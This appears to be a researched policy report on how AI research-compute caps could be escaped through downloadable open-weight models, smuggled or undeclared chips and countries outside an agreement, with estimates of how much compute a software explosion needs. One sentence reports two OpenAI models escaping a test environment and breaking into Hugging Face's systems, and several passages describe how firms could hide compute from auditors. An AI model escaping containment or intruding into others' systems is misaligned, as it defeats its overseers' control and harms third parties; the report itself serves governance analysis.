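# What inference caps cannot reach: open and stolen AI models, smuggled chips and countries outside an agreement

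## What an inference cap is and what a regulator must see to enforce it

An inference cap is a legal or agreed limit on how much computing anyone may use to run AI systems that do AI research. Its advocates hope to slow a software explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software speeds up the next improvement, without any need for more chips. As of early December 2026, such caps exist only as proposals. A government that adopted one could enforce it only on computers that a regulator can see and has power over. Home computers, smuggled chips and data centers in countries that never joined an agreement could all be beyond the regulator's reach.

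### Chips, weights and automated researchers

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. To train a model, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through it, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Training the largest models occupies a big data center for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the model after training. Someone loads the finished weights onto chips and gives the model a question or task, and the chips compute the answer.

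A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips without the developer's help or knowledge. Developers of open-weight models put this file online for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep it on their own servers and sell access.

The chips are specialized processors, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Because they differ a good deal in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second in "dense" arithmetic, meaning without a shortcut for skipping zeros. A chip with twice that rating counts as two H100e. The unit is crude, because inference also depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast the chip can read it, but it lets analysts add up different kinds of chips.

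Inference matters here because an automated researcher is one or more running copies of a model doing the work of one human AI researcher. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes chips, so the number of chips determines the number of researchers. If a company has *C* chips, uses a fraction *f* of them to run AI researchers, and can run *k* researchers per chip, it has *C* × *f* × *k* automated researchers. An inference cap limits *f*, or the product of *C* and *f*. It does not directly limit *k*, which rises whenever someone finds a more efficient way to run the model. A cap written as a percentage also leaves *C* unlimited, so a company that doubles its chips doubles its automated researchers.

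Researchers also test ideas by training and running small models, and these experiments compete for the same chips. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more computing means both more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. For that reason, most of the 2026 proposals limit a wider category than inference, usually "capabilities R&D", which includes training, experiments and running AI researchers.

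Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying large training runs, though they are easier to spot, would not be enough because research would continue during the delay. Better algorithms would accumulate and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumed, and other countries could steal them in the meantime. In a later post, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's forecasting model to estimate that delaying one major training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

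### The proposals of 2026

Much of the debate is known as "pacing the frontier", after an open letter that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories; the think tank IFP later put the total at over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure probably helped the letter attract signatures.

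The letter did not say what those tools would be. A first detailed answer came within about a week in *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. The post set out four options for US law, which the group called tentative.

The simplest inference cap is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend 100% of their computing on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training or research. Companies could still make a little progress, since they could generate and store training data before the pause, and their human staff could keep making inference more efficient.

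A longer-lasting version would require a company to devote at least 70% of its computing to outside customers and at least 25% to "transparent" safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. The minimum for customer inference limits all other uses, including inference for the company's own AI researchers. "Transparent" means that the company publishes the code and results from that quarter of its computing, with limited exceptions. The group chose publication because most research mixes safety with capabilities and an outsider can hardly tell them apart. A company that slipped capabilities work into the published share would pay for the computing and then give the findings to its competitors. The group still expects some leakage, and when it modeled the policy it assumed that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would, bringing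 the effective capabilities share to 10%.

As an alternative to shares, the group suggests limiting which models may do research. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some minimum time earlier, "perhaps 9 months". The faster models improve, the more this rule would restrict companies. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest when progress is slow, but it would be far behind during a software explosion. The group considers this an advantage, partly because people who doubt that an explosion is coming would have little reason to object.

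The fourth option limits risk directly rather than through proxies. Independent assessors would estimate each company's monthly chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1%. The group regards this as the best regime if done well, but concedes that the assessments are subjective, that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a malicious government could abuse the system more easily than a fixed percentage.

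The AI Futures Project wrote that purely domestic rules could gain "at most a year or so" of time, because it expects China to catch up in about a year if the United States halted. An international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades. Two members of the project, Larsen and Dean (2026), later developed the share rule into a fuller plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they thought was most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used the time to build something more durable.

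Shorter limits on the age of models delay automation less. Lifland projected that making a new model wait 60 to 90 days before it may do AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rated the two kinds of rule as about equally good, with caps perhaps slightly ahead. They would combine them if politics allowed, since a cap slows things immediately and an age limit does more later. All these numbers come from one group's modeling, and Lifland stresses that his are medians of wide distributions. They are useful for comparing rules but deserve much less weight as forecasts.

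It also matters where the computing for safety comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the model, only cuts to capabilities research delay new capabilities, so moving computing from customers to safety does not change when they arrive. The 5% is therefore the part of the 70/25/5 proposal that slows an explosion. The results also give a reason not to rely on delay. In the baseline case, taking computing for safety only from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one percentage point more. That result depends on the assumed budget and on how quickly safety research is assumed to produce results.

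None of these limits is law. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", which would limit speed through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Earlier in November, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice or had bill text for it. The bills that members of Congress have announced would impose bans rather than caps. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's plan to forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a bill against superintelligence. President Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed on independent audits in September,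 but the accord is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

### What an auditor has to see

Enforcing a limit on AI research requires several measurements, some harder than others. An auditor may have to know which chips exist, what work they are doing, who ordered that work, and which model is doing it. The table compares these measurements with the rules that the AI Futures Project and Amodei have proposed.

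| Rule | Chips | Workload | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing to outside customers | Every chip the company uses | Whether the job is inference | Whether the customer is a genuine outsider | Not needed |
| Shares for customers, safety and capabilities | Every chip, in a common unit | Which category the job belongs to | Outsider or employee | Capability, if the government adjusts the shares |
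| Minimum model age, or a waiting period | Every chip, to rule out hidden use | Whether the job counts as AI research | Outsider or employee | Which weights are running, and their age |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Every chip | Which jobs automate AI research | Outsider or employee | Capability, behavior and safeguards |

The entries in the column for chips hardly vary. Lifland points out that a company could break even an age limit, which does not mention computing, by running the forbidden model on machines the auditor does not know about. The same trick would defeat nearly any rule short of switching the chips off. He therefore splits verification into checking that the known computing is doing what the company claims and checking that there is no hidden computing.

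Chips are the easiest of the four things to find, at least in bulk. According to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, large-scale AI development needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power, a regulator can count the chips and rate their speed, and very few firms can make them. A United Nations brief (2025) likewise lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Chips are also physical objects that a seller can withhold, unlike model weights that are already online.

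*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the website version of the 15% plan, describes how a company would account for its workloads. The company logs every job on its chips with the user, the type of chip, the hours and, for inference, the model. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100e. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, the cap reduces capabilities R&D's share of computing from 64% to 19% and raises customers' share from 19% to 51%.

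They admit that the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, a sizeable breach of the cap but far short of a return to 64%. Two of the evasions that worry them most don't require a deliberate lie. Staff may label a capabilities project as something else, or the company may benefit from work done on computing outside its own accounts.

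The user's identity matters because a developer could have another firm run its model as an ordinary paying customer, generate training data, and send the data back. The log would correctly show inference for a customer, but the research would still go ahead. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and that auditors inside the companies have the same access as employees. It thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough by themselves, though auditors would be better.

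A regulator can easily identify a model when its developer cooperates. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer would then wait a fixed number of days from the filing date before using that version for anything except safety tests. This proposal helps only with developers who file, and someone running a stolen copy in another country has no reason to do so.

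### Undeclared chips, unknown uses and missing authority

All of these enforcement measures assume that the company is in the regulator's country and has given the regulator access to its records. Computing can escape a cap for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some chips are undeclared, so the regulator does not know that they exist or does not know where they are. These include smuggled chips, the machines of a covert government project, and small clusters below a registration threshold, the size above which an owner must report chips to the authorities. Every registration scheme needs some threshold, because millions of people own a graphics card that can run a small model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the race to superintelligence, has proposed a very strict threshold of 16 H100e, but even that leaves out home computers.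 A regulator has to detect undeclared chips through sales records, power use, informants or inspections.

Other chips are in registered data centers, but the regulator still cannot tell what they are computing. A cloud company that rents out machines knows who pays the bill, but it may know little about the program the customer runs. Even a cooperative AI developer can lack this kind of information, because some business customers buy service on the condition that the provider keeps no record of their data. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log then holds the number of words processed but no transcript. Counting chips more carefully would not solve this problem. The regulator would need logs, checks on customers' identities, or hardware that reports what kind of work it is doing.

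Finally, a regulator may know exactly where a data center is and roughly what it does but have no power over its owner. US law does not bind a Chinese company in China, and an agreement does not bind a state that refused to sign it. Inspection cannot solve this problem, so the remaining options are to persuade the state to join, as the United States and China do in AI Futures Project's recommended scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, or to limit the chips and models that reach it.

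The categories overlap. A smuggled chip in a Chinese data center is both undeclared and beyond American authority, so a US agency could not apply the cap to it even after tracing it. When a foreign developer rents chips in a third country, the regulator may not know what they are used for and may also have no power to compel the company renting them out.

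## How much computing a software explosion would need

Chips beyond a regulator's reach threaten an inference cap only if someone can do enough AI research on them. That depends on how many automated researchers the chips can run, how much those researchers' discoveries speed up later ones, and how much computing is used to test ideas (experiment compute). Published estimates exist for all three, but those for experiment compute differ so widely that they support opposite conclusions about small projects.

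### From chips to automated researchers

In the formula *C* × *f* × *k*, the hard term to measure is *k*, the number of researchers one chip can run. It equals the output of a chip divided by the output one researcher uses, so the full conversion is:

automated researchers = chips × output per chip × share used for inference ÷ output one researcher uses

Dollars are an easier measure of output than words, because OpenAI publishes its researchers' use of AI in dollars. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 report summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), says the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, it costs $60 a day, so $2,400 rents 40 of them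 for a day. A pool of 100,000 H100e would then cover the daily use of 2,500 median researchers if it ran only inference, or 625 if a quarter of it did.

The number of allotments the pool can supply depends on the assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. At $2, an allotment takes 50 chips and the pool supplies 2,000 allotments; at $4, an allotment takes 25 chips and the pool supplies 4,000. OpenAI's list prices also cover its profit and other costs, so the agents probably used fewer chips than $2,400 would rent. If serving them cost half the list price, the pool would supply 5,000 allotments at $2.50 per chip-hour.

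Treating an allotment as a researcher would be a larger error. The $2,400 paid for help to a human, who chose the problem and judged the results. According to The Rundown AI, in October the agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), an earlier report under the same main title, adds that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. So 2,500 allotments without 2,500 humans would produce much less than 2,500 OpenAI researchers do.

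Use is also rising fast. In mid-August the median user spent a little over $600 a day, the equivalent of about 10 chips, and the heaviest tenth of users each spent more than $7,000, or about 117 chips. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes a trend that fits the rise from August to October. The same 100,000 chips would have supplied 10,000 researchers at the median level of use in August but only 2,500 in October, because researchers were giving their agents more to do. Forty chips per researcher is therefore a rough unit for comparing pools of chips, and a poor guide to what a complete replacement for a researcher would need.

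The computing needed to match one human expert could be far higher at first. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider the possibility that early systems would need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million running copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. A software explosion could sustain itself because better software would reduce the number of chips needed per researcher, allowing the same chips to do more research.

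### When discoveries speed up the next discoveries

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, illustrate the feedback with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

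Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If this pattern continued forever, progress would become infinite eight months after the start. In reality, physical limits would end the acceleration at some point, though possibly a distant one.

Which of these two outcomes occurs depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful work, whether by running more copies of a model or a better one. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which at *r* = 0.7 is 35% longer. Progress could still be uncomfortably fast at that value. If the first doubling took one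 month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

One can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. The research group Epoch AI did this for several fields and got 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. None of these estimates is for language models. Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI at 1 to 4 under historical conditions, in which researchers had more chips every year. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is held fixed.

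Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it because better training also makes models more capable. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would not be growing, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because ideas would be harder to find by 2030. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the probability that progress would accelerate at about 60%. Each of the five adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so a moderate mistake in any of them could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

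The condition *r* > 1 does not include the number of chips. In the toy model, a project that began with ten researchers would finish the eight-month sequence in about 24 days, but a project with one researcher would accelerate too. If *r* were all that mattered, a shortage of chips could delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### Why thinking may not be enough

Research needs experiments as well as labor. To describe how far one input can replace the other, economists use a production function:

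*Y* = (*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labor, human or automated. All three equal 1 for a leading AI company today. The weight *a* sets the relative importance of compute and labor, and *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson applies the formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with *a* = 0.5.

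When *ρ* is negative, experiment compute limits how much extra labor can speed up progress. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero and the formula reduces to *Y* = *a*^(1/*ρ*) × *K*. With *a* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.2, the multiplier is 0.5^(−5), or 32. A company with today's experiment compute and unlimited brilliant labor could go at most 32 times as fast as now, and a project with a tenth of that compute could reach at most 3.2 times today's pace. The ceiling rises without limit as *ρ* approaches zero, and at zero there is no ceiling.

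The small project is slow long before it reaches the ceiling. The table compares its pace with that of a leading company today, assuming the project has a tenth of the company's experiment compute and various amounts of labor.

| *ρ* | 10 times today's labor | 100 times today's labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 102 |
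| 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | No ceiling |

At *ρ* = −0.2, a project with ten times the labor of a leading company but a tenth of its experiment compute makes 0.6 times as much progress. It would need roughly 80 times the company's labor to match today's pace.

Those rows also overstate the small project's pace, because they ignore that its labor uses chips that could have run experiments. In a round-number example, a leading company runs experiments on 100,000 H100e and has 1,000 researchers, while a small project has 20,000 H100e in all. If the project splits its chips evenly, it has a tenth of the company's experiment compute. At 40 chips each, the other 10,000 chips run 250 AI researchers, a quarter of the company's number. With *ρ* = −0.2, the project's pace is 0.15 times the company's. Moving 5,000 chips from experiments to inference lowers this to 0.12, and moving 5,000 the other way lowers it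 to 0.14.

To have ten times the company's labor on those 10,000 chips, and so reach the 0.6 in the table, the project would have to run a full researcher on a single H100e, a fortieth of the computing used in the example. Escaping a cap lets a project divide its existing chips however it likes but doesn't give it more of them.

### Whether experiments really are a bottleneck

The ceiling depends on *ρ*, which nobody has measured well for AI research. Epoch AI borrowed an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to *ρ* = −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six times today's pace even for a leading company. Estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson thinks these numbers are a poor guide to AI.

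In the economic studies, the ratio of labor to capital usually varies by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The studies also tend to cover short periods. In the long run, businesses find new methods that use more of whatever is plentiful, and estimates of *ρ* move closer to zero. A factory may need decades to reorganize this way, but fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks. The studies also count workers without adjusting for how smart or fast they are. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

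Davidson's argument about efficiency matters more for a small project. Researchers need computing to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce how much each experiment takes. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a project with a tenth of the leading company's chips can run as many experiments at a given level of capability as that company could before the improvement. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and those grow along with the models. Davidson replies that over the past decade the world had enough computing for fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

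Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks a company with unlimited superhuman labor could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize all its software, and he doubts that these changes would produce less than a tenfold speedup. This is a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and someone who believes in the bottleneck could accept the low ceiling. He settles on a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms, at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

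He concludes that in that range of *ρ*, the bottleneck would hardly matter early in an explosion. But he assumed a project with all of today's experiment compute. With a hundred times the labor, such a project would go 6 times as fast as today at *ρ* = −0.2 and 10 times as fast at *ρ* = 0, a modest difference. With only a tenth of the experiment compute, it would go 1.0 and 3.2 times as fast as today. A small project runs into the bottleneck earlier because the bottleneck depends on the ratio of labor to experiments.

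Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If chips and researchers can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by buying many more chips per employee. If the two must be used together, the ratio of chips to employees should have risen much less.

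Their results are estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). The inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The basic version gave 2.58, which implies no bottleneck. When they replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

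The difference between these estimates could matter a great deal to a project with few chips. With an elasticity of 2.58, and again with *a* = 0.5, the production function implies that a project with ten times the labor and a tenth of the experiment compute would progress at 3.5 times today's pace. It would make good progress even with hardly any experiments. With an elasticity of zero, the same project would progress at a tenth of today's pace, however many researchers it had. Better algorithms would not help it, because they make the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion as the experiments. It could still work on smaller models, for which its experiments would be big enough, but it would then fall behind on capability.

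The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. They are more confident in their theoretical argument that, if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without automation, which they find implausible.

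In interviews for the scenario *AI 2027*, AI researchers estimated that they would be 40% slower with a tenth of their computing, which means working at 0.6 of their original pace. For the same cut with no change in labor, the production function gives 0.3, whether *ρ* is −0.2 or 0. The researchers were guessing about a situation that few of them had been in, but if they were right, a shortage of chips would slow a small project less than the table suggests.

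### How fast an explosion could run on fewer chips

Davidson and Houlden set *ρ* to zero, so that no hard ceiling exists, and simulate what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. They assume that AI can then replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labor. At 40 chips for each human researcher's worth of labor, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 36 million H100e, so the simulation begins when AI researchers need far less computing than OpenAI's agents do now.

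The number of chips stays constant from then on. Software progress starts at 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8, and speeds up or slows down according to *r*. This gives software alone about a 60% chance of producing three or more years of overall AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of producing ten or more. Since software has accounted for roughly half of recent progress, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers, and they warn that AI may have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. AI may already have begun to do so, since The Rundown AI reports that the evaluation group METR measured progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged AI assistance the likely main cause.

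The simulation models a leading company, but its equations can also be applied to a project with fewer chips. Research effort has diminishing returns because people or programs working in parallel interfere with each other. With the median values, cutting both labor and experiment compute to a tenth slows research by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four. A second version of the formula in the same paper gives a factor of about six. The explosion would follow the same course, but a stage that took the leading company one year would take four to six years on a tenth of the chips and 16 to 40 years on a hundredth.

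By the same reasoning, a project with a sixth of the chips would run at about a third of the speed. Its chance of fitting three years of progress into one year would be the same as the leading company's chance of fitting them into four months, which Davidson and Houlden put at about 40%. So losing five sixths of its chips would lower a project's chance only from about 60% to 40%. This holds only if the project already has a model that can do all the research and *ρ* is zero.

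If *ρ* is negative, the ceiling means a project needs a minimum amount of compute to reach a given pace. At *ρ* = −0.2, matching today's pace with unlimited labor takes at least 3% or so of a leading company's experiment compute. Going six times as fast, which would fit three years of overall progress into one, takes at least 19%. At *ρ* = −0.1, these minimums fall to about 0.1% and 0.6%, within reach of quite small projects. At *ρ* = −0.4, matching today's pace takes 18%, and six times that pace is slightly out of reach even for the leading company. These percentages assume experiments stay as efficient as they are today. If Davidson is right that experiments that need less compute can substitute for more chips, the percentages would fall as software improved.

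### Work that takes time however many chips there are

A company with a million automated researchers might not be able to keep them all usefully busy. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares the problem to a robot factory that wants to make its robots more cheaply. The factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Many AI experiments likewise have steps that must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but do not shorten any single chain of steps. The researchers also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

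Most growth models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers but still let progress become arbitrarily fast with enough of them. Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, adds a limit on how many can usefully work at once, which rises as coordination methods improve. If the limit rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual predictions of an explosion still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If it rises more slowly than AI technology, automation speeds up progress but does not make it keep accelerating.

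Such a limit would reduce the advantage of having many chips. Suppose only 1,000 automated researchers could work together productively on a problem. At 40 chips each, they would need 40,000 H100e, and a company that could run 100,000 researchers would gain little from the other 99,000. The small project would be closer to the leader than its number of chips suggests, although an explosion would be less likely for both. Trammell notes that the limit applies to the number of researchers, so AI systems could still speed up research by becoming smarter or by thinking less alike. Hardly anyone has studied how high the limit is. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the team size at which extra agents start duplicating work.

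Training a new model is different, because a shortage of chips slows it directly. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month training run. On a tenth of the chips, it would take about 20 months. In their example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient, which lets the developer train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. The small project would need a tenfold gain just to get back to two months, leaving only a threefold gain for a bigger model or a shorter run. In the meantime, it could improve its existing models by fine-tuning them (brief additional training) or writing better software around them, neither of which takes nearly as many chips.

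## Open-weight models on consumer hardware

Home computers are the smallest and most numerous machines that could escape a cap. An owner needs only a good model, and several are free to download. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put its weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page).

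Moonshot published the model under its own license. The license for its predecessor, Kimi K3, for example, requires a company that sells access to K3 and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially (Willison, 2026). Such terms hardly affect hobbyists, and the risk of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone hiding from a regulator.

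### How far behind the best open model is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag runs from the public release of the first closed model with at least the same score on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis to the date the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, when it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

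Most other measurements, all of earlier open models, give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open models in the first part of 2026. The summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested hacking ability and found the open model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

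The type of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models are four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train toward a public test, on purpose or by accident, so its scores probably overstate the ability of models whose developers have worked on it hardest.

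K3.1 Pro shows a similar discrepancy. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But it ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' sessions, though it was first among open models. Its predecessor, K3, did much worse than the top US models at turning known software flaws into working attacks, which was tested in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, as reported by Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

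Most problems in AI research have no published test, so the lag on secret benchmarks is probably the better guide to how far the open model trails in this work. It is plausibly eight months or more behind, and three months is an optimistic estimate. The true gap is even larger, because AI companies do research with unreleased models, which none of these comparisons include.

### Why nobody can take a release back

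If a government ordered Hugging Face to delete a model's page, the copies people had already downloaded would remain. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. When Willison wrote about them, seven companies were already offering the model through a single marketplace, each presumably with its own copy. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, cites a ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. That total must include many repeat downloads by automated systems, and most of the files were surely much smaller than K3. Even so, a recall would have to find every copy, because any that remained could be used to make more.

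The start date of a cap therefore sets a minimum for how capable the AI outside it will be. If open releases stopped on the same day, the best free model would be about as good as the best closed models had been three to eight months earlier. No freely available model would be able to do AI research by itself if the cap started before closed models could. If it started more than about eight months after they could, anyone could download a model that does the research, and a limit on registered data centers would no longer control who runs it. By Raschka's measure the lag is only three months, so a government would have only that long after closed models reach this point to start the cap.

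An American cap would not stop Moonshot from publishing a better model next year. If the cap slowed American companies while Moonshot kept improving its models, open models would catch up with closed ones.

The minimum can also rise without any new release, since owners can train a model further and write better software around it. Moonshot, for example, made K3.1 Pro by keeping K3 as the base and adding much more post-training, the stage after the main training run in which a model practices tasks. The score rose from 0.9% to 5.1% on Agent Arena, which measures how much more often a model improves a session than the average model does. Moonshot used a company's computing power for this, so a hobbyist could not have done the same at home, but a well-funded group outside a cap might.

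### Fitting a model into graphics cards

A computer runs a model quickly only if the weights fit in fast memory close to the processor. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits and then round it to 4 bits for use, which lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a trillion parameters take 500 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 of them for the weights alone.

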